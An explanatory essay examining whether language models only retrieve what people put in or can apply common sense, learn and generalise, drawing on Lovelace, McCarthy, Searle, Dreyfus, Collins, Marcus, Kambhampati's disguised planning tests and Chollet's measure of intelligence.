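# Whether current computers can make sense of information or apply common sense beyond what people have put into them

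## What the claim says and where a present-day system's knowledge comes from

In 1843, Ada Lovelace considered whether a computing machine, then unfinished, could do more than return what people put into it, and answered no. Today the question mostly concerns large language models (models for short), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to predict text and then usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A common view is roughly that models memorise and look things up, cannot use common sense to go beyond what they hold, and cannot teach themselves anything, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not near. AGI means a system able to do or learn about as wide a range of mental work as people can.

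That makes four claims, and people who accept one often take the rest along with it:

1. Present systems only store and retrieve what people gave them (the retrieval claim).
2. They cannot extend what they hold by common sense, the everyday knowledge and inference by which people see what follows from what they hear or read (the common-sense claim).
3. They cannot learn on their own (the learning claim).
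4. Therefore AGI is not near (the forecast).

The retrieval claim often causes confusion because it can mean either that everything in the machine came from people or that the machine can only return what people put in. Most of what a schoolchild knows also came from other people, but that doesn't mean the child can only recite it. *Machines, minds and computers*, a free introductory course from the Open University, accepts the popular refrain that a machine is "only as intelligent as the program it's given", then asks whether it matters where an intelligent program came from.

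In its strictest form, the retrieval claim would imply the next two, because a system that only returned what people gave it would neither infer nor learn. Disproving the retrieval claim would not disprove the other two, however. A pocket calculator produces answers that nobody stored in it, but it has no common sense.

Learning and common sense can each exist without the other. In *Programs with Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1958) described a checkers program by Arthur Samuel that improved through play. It adjusted the weight it gave to various factors in judging a position, and it stored old games so that it could try something else when it reached a position from which it had once lost. The program learned, but only in a narrow way that the programmer had foreseen, and it had no everyday knowledge. Conversely, a system might draw every ordinary inference a person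 would draw but retain nothing from one day to the next, just as some people with severe amnesia still reason well.

The forecast needs its own support, separate from the three claims about present systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, accepts much of the criticism. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, he describes how a model that had seemed clever gives nonsense when a question falls outside its training. He also says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will one day match people in every domain, though he thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs". How long those breakthroughs will take is a separate question from what today's models lack. Someone could also reject all three claims and still expect AGI to come late, for example because of cost or because physical work proves hard.

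### Databases, rule programs and trained models

The retrieval claim is true of a simple database, and much of its plausibility comes from thinking of a computer as one. In a railway's lost-property office, for example, a clerk types in a record for each item, and a search for "umbrella" returns the records that contain that word. If the clerk typed "brolly", the search won't find the item unless somebody has programmed the search to treat the two words as synonyms.

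A program of hand-written rules goes further, because it can give advice on a combination of facts that nobody has entered before. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections. Each of its rules paired a pattern with an action. MYCIN asked about the patient, carried out the actions of the rules whose patterns matched the answers, and eventually recommended an antibiotic. According to McCarthy's lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as specialists who had to work in the same way.

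But MYCIN could use only the knowledge people had written into its rules. When a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of fluid loss long before then. MYCIN's rules did not cover death or what a treatment does to a patient over time. When a user entered the name of a newly discovered bacterium, it replied "unrecognized response". Somebody had to write a new rule for every such gap, a way of improving programs that McCarthy called "education by brain surgery".

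Nobody writes the rules in a trained model. The model is a network of simple units in layers, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training sets these weights from examples, and that useful features emerge in the process. In a network for images, for example, early layers may come to respond to edges, and later layers combine edges into shapes and faces. Engineers choose the network's design, data and training goal, but not what a given weight will stand for, and they usually can't tell what it stands for after training.

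### From text to a working model

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, puts the training text alone at more than 10 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected from about 2018 to December 2025, data from partner organisations, and, subject to privacy settings, people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI also had experienced professionals create examples of real office work. Other models, including GPT-5.4, generated some of the material. Anthropic likewise lists synthetic data from other models among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The phrase "what people put in" is therefore slightly imprecise, although the models that wrote the synthetic text had themselves learned largely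 from human writing.

In pre-training, which comes next, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. For example, the text might be "She opened her umbrella because it had started to", and the next word "rain". A common measure of the error, called the loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Early in training *p* might be 0.02, for a loss of about 3.9. An algorithm then works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and makes that change. Later *p* might be 0.6 and the loss about 0.5. Over weeks or months, and trillions of tokens, this procedure searches for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible. Linking umbrellas to rain improves prediction, so training tends to build that link into the weights in some form, without a programmer typing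 in a rule.

The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers next train it on worked examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. LeCun objects that the possible questions are endless and that experts who write example answers are expensive. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model produces many attempts at a task, and people rate them or, if the task is a program or a mathematical proof, software checks them. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When software does the checking, people supply the problem and the test, and the model generates the successful solution. This matters for the retrieval claim because the weights then change in response to text that no person wrote.

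Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but its context varies. The context is the text the model can read while working, including instructions, documents, the conversation so far and its own notes. According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's most capable model has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Information about anything after that date has to reach the model through the context.

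A model can use its context to pick up a new task as well as missing facts. For example, if the context lists six items from a lost-property office, each with the office's private code, the model may work out the scheme and code a seventh item correctly, even though neither the scheme nor the codes appeared in its training data. This is called in-context learning, which means that the model does better because of material in its context while its weights stay unchanged. It loses the ability when the six examples are removed.

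Tools can add more information to the context. When a model requests a web search, the software around it runs the search and places the results in the context, so the model can answer questions about last week's events. Similar software can save the model's notes to a file and load them in a later session.

None of this changes the weights, and on that ground Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models "learn essentially nothing" and that human experts do the learning for them, by collecting new data and building a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a milder account, in which developers keep a released model current by fine-tuning it repeatedly and connecting it to databases of recent facts. In both accounts, people arrange the learning. A user's correction in a chat may enter the training data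 of a later model, if the company selects it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes that model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier one, so its training did not simply continue from its predecessor's weights. Whether in-context learning counts as learning is partly a matter of definition, and those who press the learning claim generally require a lasting change.

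### Three ways of going beyond what people entered

People who argue over whether a machine can get "beyond" its input often have different things in mind.

One is a consequence of what the machine already holds. A pocket calculator given 4,817 × 2,936 shows 14,142,712. Quite possibly nobody had ever worked out that product, and certainly nobody had stored it in the calculator. The user gets an answer they did not have before, although a critic may say the calculator added nothing because the rules of multiplication already fixed that answer. LeCun remarks that filling in tables of logarithms was once a career for a mathematician. Taken literally, the retrieval claim fails even for a pocket calculator, and anyone who wants to defend it has to mean something narrower.

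Another is a pattern that nobody wrote down. Suppose the lost-property office trains a small network on ten years of its records and the weather reports, and the network predicts the most umbrellas on days when the rain stops before the evening rush. The clerks recorded individual umbrellas, and none of them entered that pattern. LeCun gives similar examples from science, such as networks that learn from data to predict the lift and drag of a flowing fluid, without a scientist first reducing the process to equations. A consequence, such as the calculator's answer, must be right if the premises are true and the arithmetic is sound, but a pattern drawn from past cases may not hold in future ones, for example if the railway changes its timetable. Researchers call it generalisation when a system predicts correctly on cases outside its training data, and memorisation when it keeps particular training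 examples so as to reproduce or match them.

The remaining kind is a new observation. If a robot lowers a thermometer into a well and records 11.3 °C, the number comes from the well, even though people built the robot and sent it there. Reasoning over stored text could not have reliably produced it. McCarthy made the same distinction for an imaginary robot physician, which would have to draw conclusions from how a patient looked. A model with web search falls in between, because most of what it finds is new to the model but was already known to whoever wrote the page. A model connected to a camera or a laboratory instrument can receive facts that nobody has yet recorded. Whether it keeps them after the context closes is a question for the learning claim.

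### McCarthy's definition of common sense

McCarthy's 1958 paper, published the following year, gave a definition of common sense that is still useful. He proposed that a program has common sense if it "automatically deduces for itself a sufficiently wide ..." of what people tell it and what it already knows.

McCarthy's example was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The program, which was only a proposal, would hold sixteen premises: the desk is at home, so is the car, one can walk about the home and drive about the county, and so on. From these it would derive a plan, to walk to the car and then drive, and start on the first step. McCarthy insisted that all the premises except the man's goal and present position should be general knowledge, already in memory before the problem arose. Otherwise the programmer would have solved the problem in advance, and the program would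 only read out the solution. He thought the intelligence, if any, lay in picking those few premises from everything in memory, and admitted he had no complete method for doing so.

The definition does not require the stored knowledge to come from any particular source. A program could have common sense by this standard even if people had typed in every fact it held, as the builders of the Cyc project later attempted to do.

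Someone who reads "she left her umbrella on the train" understands at once that she has got off, that she no longer has the umbrella, and that it is probably travelling away from her. She probably didn't mean to leave it, she may get wet if it rains on the way home, and she could sensibly ask at the lost-property office. Hardly any of this is in the sentence. The reader infers it from general knowledge, such as that trains go on after passengers get off, that things left in a vehicle move with it, that umbrellas keep off rain, and that people forget them. A database could return the sentence but not draw these inferences, and a program in the style of MYCIN could draw them only if its author had thought of umbrellas and trains beforehand.

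The definition is open to dispute because it doesn't specify how wide "sufficiently wide" is or exactly what counts as "immediate." Anyone who tests a machine for common sense therefore has to decide which of these conclusions it should reach.

McCarthy took up a further difficulty in his later lecture. Suppose we now learn that the woman's brother stayed on the train and picked up the umbrella. Nothing in the original sentence was false, but the advice about the lost-property office no longer applies. If we then learn that he left the umbrella on his seat, the advice is good again. Deduction in mathematical logic does not work this way, because a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. McCarthy called the everyday kind of reasoning nonmonotonic and described its results as conjectures, appropriate on the facts so far and open to withdrawal. By that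 account, the word "deduces" in his own definition was too strict, because a program that could only add conclusions would still send the woman to the lost-property office after learning that her brother had the umbrella.

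## The view that computers only return what people put in

Lovelace gave her answer in the notes to her translation of an article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed and never finished. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform, so a person had to know the procedure first. She still thought it could do more than arithmetic. It might compose music if someone could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form, and preparing mathematics for the engine would probably help people understand mathematics itself in new ways.

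One of the mathematician Alan Turing's two replies in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) was that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out what his instructions would lead to. He thought people who denied this were assuming that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. An objector might say that the surprise happens in the person and does the machine no credit. Turing answered that the same is true of a surprise from a book or another person.

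Turing's other reply was that a machine could learn. He proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and educating it with rewards and punishments. He added that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the pupil. This is a stronger objection to Lovelace's claim. Engineers know how to specify the training of a language model, and the trained model will translate a poem, though nobody knows how to specify that translation step by step. Samuel reported in 1959 that his checkers program had learned to play better than he did. Lovelace's sentence has therefore turned out false as a prediction about what machines would do. It remains largely true as a claim about credit, because no performance by a machine could refute the fact that people supplied the design, the examples and the goal.

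### Searle's Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle granted machines far more ability than Lovelace did, but still denied that they understood anything. His target in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a family of programs, written by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but a reader can tell that he didn't, and a program supplied with facts about restaurants could give the same answer. Some researchers concluded that such a program understood the story.

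Searle, who read no Chinese, imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him three bundles of Chinese writing containing background facts about restaurants, a story, and some questions. He uses the rulebook to choose which characters to send back, going only by the shapes of the characters he has received. With a good enough rulebook, his answers match those of a native reader. He has now done everything the computer does, but he doesn't know that any of it concerns hamburgers, as he would if the questions were in English.

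In later work he condensed the reasoning to a few lines:

1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. A mind has contents, since its thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough to give anything a mind.

The room is meant to support the third line. According to the systems reply, it fails because the man is only one part of a system, and understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rulebook and papers. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the entire system and still know no Chinese. Defenders of the reply respond that if the memorised program amounts to a second mind running on the man's brain, his own ignorance is not evidence about what that mind understands, just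 as a single nerve cell's ignorance of English is not evidence about whether its owner knows English.

Scale also affects how we react to the story. A model that uses 100 billion weights for every token performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one. A man doing one operation a second would need about 6,000 years for a single token, so intuitions about somebody leafing through a rulebook may be a poor guide. This doesn't show that the slow process would understand anything, but it makes it seem less obvious that it wouldn't.

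According to the robot reply, Searle is right that symbols shut in a room mean nothing, but putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms would give its symbol for a hamburger some connection with hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols, and he would not know that they came from a camera or that the symbols he sent back moved an arm. Searle also said that anyone who asks for a camera has already admitted that handling symbols is not enough. Whether his answer succeeds depends on whether the man has to know about the link between the symbols and the world, or the link only has to exist.

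Searle considered human beings machines of a kind and did not think that only souls could understand. He held that brains produce understanding through their biology, in a way that running a program does not reproduce. His Chinese Room story assumes from the start that the program's answers are perfect, so nothing a program did could count against him, and his argument predicts no failures. A model could do every office job and remain a Chinese Room, so citing Searle does not show that machines will lack common sense in practice or that AGI is far off.

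### The octopus and the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to convey by them, which is usually about something outside language. They argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation because it receives the expressions without the intentions behind them.

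They illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked for B, the octopus may still pass for B by offering stock praise. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

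Unlike the Chinese Room, this story ends with a failure that can be tested for. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the bear message and the words "Three plus five equals", and it did badly with both. They argued that no model trained purely on text could do even the sum. Brown and colleagues (2020) soon contradicted that prediction in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reporting that GPT-3, also a pure text predictor, correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in their test after seeing a few worked examples in its context. A supporter can reply that GPT-3's much larger body of text contains far more about sums and bears than two islanders' chat, and that producing the right words is still not meaning them. With that reply, the argument becomes like Searle's in that no test result could refute it.

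Its principle has drawn three main answers. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), point out that people often talk about things they could not identify. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still ask whether elms are dying out, because other speakers' use of the word traces back to the trees. A model's words might also refer to things through other speakers' use of them.

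The remaining answer is empirical. What people write depends on how the world is, so a good enough predictor of text may have to form some representation of the world. Small networks trained only on lists of moves in a board game appear to form a representation of the board. Bender and Koller could accept part of this, because their claim was about form alone and they allowed that other kinds of data could supply meaning. Current systems often train on images too, and on programs that software has run and checked, so they no longer quite match the octopus in the story, which had only form to learn from.

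### Knowledge that nobody can state

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his argument on skill instead of meaning. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he traced the ambition behind artificial intelligence to Plato, for whom people who could not put their know-how into explicit instructions, such as cooks who went by taste, had only belief, not knowledge. Leibniz admitted that the finest skills of the trades were unwritten, but thought people could write them down, since practice was "just another theory more complex and particular". Dreyfus thought they couldn't. He saw no reason in principle why an artificial agent made of components sufficiently like ours should not work, but he doubted that a digital computer would be enough.

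Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, revives the case with an example from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, and for a given tilt the curvature of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed cuts the curvature to a quarter. Cyclists do this without knowing the rule, and learning it wouldn't make them ride better. Polanyi called such know-how tacit knowledge. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart added that novices follow explicit rules and experts mostly don't, so an expert who tries to state the rules falls back to a lower level of skill. If so, a program built from experts' statements would miss much of their expertise. MYCIN's high scores suggest that stated rules can work well in a narrow field, though its advice on cholera is the kind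 of error Dreyfus would have expected.

The computer scientist Peter Denning extends the argument to language models. The publisher's announcement of his book *Turing's Mistake* (2026), headed *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five domains of tacit knowledge that he says elude machine learning:

- common-sense knowledge, for which his evidence is that forty years of work on Cyc did not make expert systems expert;
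- everyday dealings with other people and with our surroundings;
- feelings and perceptions;
- performance skills, such as those of a violinist who plays beautifully and cannot tell a pupil how;
- social and historical culture.

Denning thinks all five stem from one obstacle, which he calls the representation problem. A computer can only work on data and instructions that somebody has encoded in physical form, and tacit knowledge is hard to encode.

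A network that learns from examples can learn what nobody can state, as Fjelland himself points out. The argument that machines cannot do this assumes that a computer can use only the knowledge people have put into statements, which was true of MYCIN. Nobody can list all the criteria by which people tell cats from dogs, yet a network can learn to sort photographs of them. Strong players of the board game Go often say only that a position has "good shape". DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned from about 150,000 human games, then from games against earlier versions of itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Fjelland concedes that AlphaGo showed that "computers can handle tacit knowledge", at least inside a world with fixed rules.

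Denning's representation problem conflates describing something with encoding it as data. A recording encodes a violinist's performance even though neither the violinist nor the engineer can describe it. A trained network's weights are also an encoding of sorts, in billions of numbers that nobody can read as statements. Denning comes close to saying this when he predicts that neural networks will form a tacit knowledge of their own that people cannot understand. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, goes further and argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as defined by the philosopher Martin Davies, who had himself denied that neural networks have it. Davies's definition is more technical than Polanyi's and requires, roughly, that a single inner state causally explain a whole family of related responses.

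Subbarao Kambhampati, writing in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the reverse problem, in which people make computers learn what they could have been given directly. He complains that engineers now turn written procedures into data so that a network can learn the procedures from it, and that researchers taught a system to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples when they could have used the puzzle's simple rules.

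So the fact that nobody can state something doesn't mean that no machine can learn it. But a machine can learn from examples only what they contain evidence of, and it may rely on the wrong evidence. Fjelland describes a network that separated wolves from huskies with 90 per cent accuracy by detecting snow, which lay in most of the wolf pictures. The researchers had picked the training pictures to produce that fault, so the case shows how such a fault can arise but is little guide to how often one does. Recordings and films of the violinist hold a great deal of information about how to play and perhaps very little about how the bow arm feels. A robot with a sense of touch could practise and gather some of that information for itself. Denning objects that it still wouldn't know how the musician feels when playing, but this objection is about experience rather than skill, and playing well wouldn't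 show whether the robot had that experience.

After his concession about AlphaGo, Fjelland still maintains that computers "are not in the world". He argues that they don't grow up, belong to a culture or act, and that they cannot grasp causes because they cannot intervene in things. He therefore predicts that computers cannot answer causal questions that a small child can, or pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His evidence was a chat with Mitsuku, a prize-winning program. When he asked whose hand he would be holding in a handshake, it called the question dumb and could not explain why. But Mitsuku worked mostly from replies that people had written by hand, so its failure is weak evidence about systems that learn. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when GPT-4.5 was told to play a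 human character, judges in five-minute chats took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. People still dispute whether that counts as a pass and what a pass would show, as the computer scientist William Rapaport sets out in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), but Fjelland's prediction about the test no longer looks safe. His premise about intervention is also weaker than it was, since a model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries a change is intervening in something, if only in a computer.

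### What people learn from one another

The sociologist Harry Collins concedes most of what Dreyfus defended. As Lowney (2026) explains in *The Rise of the Machine*, Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but so far have not. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, which Collins thinks science could in principle also make explicit. He holds that only collective tacit knowledge, which people have through belonging to a society, cannot be reduced to rules. Lowney answers "Not really" to the question of whether self-driving cars refute Collins, although driving in traffic does require some sense of what other road users expect.

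Applied to language models, this view concerns the sources they learn from. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe a study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a critique of their methods by a physics professor. One called it professionally done, but none planned to follow it up, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style seemed off, and attacks on relativity were out of date. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists develop such judgement over years of talk in small groups, and that little of this talk reaches print in time. For example, early builders of one type of laser failed if they placed a heavy capacitor on the bench. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept a wire short. People did not generally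 understand, or write down, why the short wire mattered until later.

If this view is right, models will do worst at the edge of research, where knowledge is still mostly spoken. Collins and Thorne report no trial in which models judged the physics paper, which would have tested this directly. They did test models on a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, which hide a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. The contestant should accept, because the first choice had a 1/3 chance of holding the car and the remaining box now has a 2/3 chance. In the variant, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models they questioned in April 2025 advised swapping. The 14 people they asked gave ten usable replies, and all ten raised the possibility that a survivor would rather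 have a goat.

The contrast is striking, but the comparison was not quite even. The people had just heard the ordinary puzzle and its solution, so anyone given the same puzzle with an apocalypse added would suspect that the apocalypse matters. The models had no such hint. Collins and Thorne also discarded four replies, two of which were just "yes" and "no" and may have come from people who never thought of the goats. The models are also all a year and a half old.

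Collins and Thorne expect later models to get the puzzle right once people have discussed it in print, and they explain earlier progress in the same way. In 2023 ChatGPT recommended the swap even when the doors were made of glass and the contestant could see the car. Later it gave the right answer. They presume this was because people had written about the glass doors or developers had put in a correction, though they accept that better design and training also improve models. But they also report that ChatGPT perfectly handled a version Collins tried with solid doors, in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. They write that how it did so "remains a puzzle". A model that could only repeat published solutions should have failed on this version, unless it was similar enough to the glass-door version for the same solution to apply.

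In *More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge* (2026), Collins, Thorne, Newbury and Evans sort the failures of models into 13 kinds and trace them mainly to where models get their information. Three kinds concern reflexivity (a system's assessment of its own knowledge), four concern dealings with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes one of the paper's main ideas, that children acquire a "classroom sensibility", a feel for when evidence is good enough and when to admit that they don't know, whereas models have a "response imperative" and answer regardless. This is a claim about behaviour, so researchers can test it by counting how often a model admits ignorance when it should. If training that rewarded such admissions fixed the fault, models could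 acquire the same habit without a childhood. Collins and Thorne imagine models that one day learn from speech, in an order that imitates human upbringing, so their argument is about how present models get their knowledge and leaves the future fairly open.

### An argument that AGI is mathematically impossible

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that artificial general intelligence is impossible, much as a perpetual motion machine is. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument as follows. The human brain is a complex system, and the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. This requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do. No such model of a complex system is possible, partly because the system's behaviour depends on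 more than its last few states, and partly because averaging over time and space loses information about the system.

Rapaport objects to the word "impossible". He says Landgrebe and Smith claim that no mathematics could ever model complex systems, but support only the claim that no known mathematics can. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Rapaport finds no proof in their book, only the opinion of eminent physicists that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not come.

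He also denies that AGI requires such a model. Engineers built steam engines without a complete model of steam. He uses "emulate" to mean reproducing a system's inner workings and "simulate" to mean getting the same results by any means, and most researchers want only the results. The results don't have to be perfect. Human drivers, who are complex systems themselves, manage with a partial picture of the road and sometimes crash, yet Landgrebe and Smith ask that self-driving cars be as reliable as mathematical proof.

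Training adds to this difficulty, because the people who train a language model have no theory of conversation and don't need one. Landgrebe and Smith rejected this approach, arguing that nobody could even begin to collect enough data for a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. They wrote that systems with inadequate models would miss puns and answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Anyone with access to a model can look for these failures. If they become rare, the claim about data is wrong, even though the brain remains hard to model.

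## The view that models generalise only close to their training data

Landgrebe and Smith doubted that anyone could collect enough data to teach a network conversation. On a milder view, models do more than look things up, because they often answer questions nobody has asked before, but they succeed when a question resembles their training data and fail, sometimes abruptly, when it lies far outside. Machines would then go somewhat beyond what people have put into them, and the dispute is over how far.

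### A network that copies even numbers

In *Deep Learning*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) describes a 1997 experiment that shows the problem on a small scale. He trained simple networks to output the same number they received, using only even numbers such as 2, 4, 8 and 12. The numbers were in binary, where 12 is 1100 and 15 is 1111, and the networks had one input unit and one output unit per digit. After training, they copied some new even numbers correctly, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network output 14.

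Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last input and the correct last output were both 0 throughout training. A training step changes the weight on a connection in proportion to the input coming through it, so the weight on a connection whose input is always 0 never changes. The network therefore learned to end every answer with 0, and learned nothing about what to do with a final 1. Adding units and layers didn't help.

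Marcus calls the region around the training examples the training space. In his terms, a network interpolates when it answers correctly inside that region and extrapolates when it does so outside. The number 15 is outside because its last digit differs from anything in training, even though it is next to 14. Marcus told Hoffmann in the interview *‘Not on the Best Path’* that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function".

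People given the same task copy the odd numbers easily. But the examples fit "always end with 0" just as well as "copy the last digit", so a learner needs some reason to prefer copying. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) suggests that copying stands out to people. The network has no information that its last input and last output concern the same digit.

Engineers can supply that information. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes two ways to make the copying task work. One applies the same small set of weights to every digit, so whatever the network learns about the other digits also holds for the last. The other turns the digits into a single number and fits a straight line. In a similar task in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018), networks learned to copy numbers from −5 to 5 and then had to copy numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. When the networks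 used units whose output levels off for large inputs, their average error was nearly as large as if they had answered 0 every time, while networks with purely linear units made almost no error.

A network can extrapolate very far if its design contains the right assumption. That assumption is obvious for copying, but nobody knows how to write it down for common sense or planning. Marcus accepted that one widely used design lets a network recognise an object anywhere in a picture, but argued that this solves only one kind of case.

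Another of his examples is now out of date. He defined a "schmister" as a sister over 10 but under 21, and pointed out that anyone who hears the definition can immediately say whether they have one. He wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning from a verbal definition. Two years later, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sensible sentence when given its definition.

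### Planning puzzles in disguise

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that models' strength is "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns the records it holds, a model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. It can therefore produce text that appears nowhere in its training data but is still pieced together from text that does.

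High scores on familiar problems can't show whether a model is retrieving answers in this way or working them out. In Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati compares such problems to the interview question of why manhole covers are round. The first candidates asked had to think, but today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

His group therefore used puzzles with the familiar words replaced and the logic unchanged. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in planning research, a hand moves blocks one at a time to reach a given arrangement. If block A is on block B and the goal is to have B on A, the plan has four steps: unstack A from B, put down A, pick up B, stack B on A. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists the words for a disguised version, in which "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb", "pick up" becomes "attack"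 and "stack" becomes "overcome". The plan is then "feast A from B, succumb A, attack B, overcome B on A". The instructions give the rules in full in the new words. Drew McDermott had introduced such disguises in 1998 to check that programs in a planning competition did not depend on a particular puzzle. The disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program, because it follows the rules whatever the words are.

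GPT-4 did much worse on planning puzzles when their wording was disguised. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), without a worked example it solved 210 of 600 ordinary puzzles, 1 of 600 disguised ones, and none when random names replaced the words. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, a model trained on ordinary planning puzzles solved no disguised ones and tended to revert to the ordinary Blocksworld actions, a mistake one would expect from retrieval.

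OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to write out long working before it answers, did much better. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary puzzles, but only 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones and 37.3 per cent of those with random names.

The gap has since narrowed much further. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks across eight kinds of puzzle, some with hundreds of blocks, for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with software. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

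| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

In its written working, Gemini often named the puzzle behind the disguise, so it might still have been drawing on what it had read about that puzzle. But it did this with only four of the eight kinds of puzzle, and its total fell by seven both on those four (from 104 to 97) and on the four it never named (from 141 to 134). If recognition explained the result, the score should have fallen further on the puzzles it did not recognise. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could use a resemblance without mentioning it, and developers may by now have trained models on other disguised puzzles. Gemini also wrote much longer working when the names were random, and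 the planner needed a tiny fraction of the computing power.

These results challenge Kambhampati's own reasoning. After testing o1, his group wrote in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) that planning cannot be "generally and robustly solved by approximate retrieval alone". If that is right, a model that solves most of the tasks a specialist planner can solve, when the names in those tasks are meaningless, is probably doing something besides approximate retrieval.

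### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, offered a general account of why skill on familiar tasks can mislead. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills within a given scope of tasks, once one allows for its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. Priors are what the system has before it starts to learn a task, whether from evolution, a programmer or earlier learning. A simplified version of his formula is:

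*I* = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of (*S* × *G*) / (*P* + *E*)

*S* is the skill the system reaches on a task, and *G* is how much the task requires beyond what practice provided. *P* is the relevant prior knowledge, and *E* is the relevant information gained from practice. *G* is 0 when the shortest program that solves the practice cases also solves the test, and it approaches 1 when that program barely helps. The full formula also weights tasks by importance and averages over different courses of practice. By this measure, a system is more intelligent if it reaches high skill on harder, less familiar tasks with less prior knowledge and practice.

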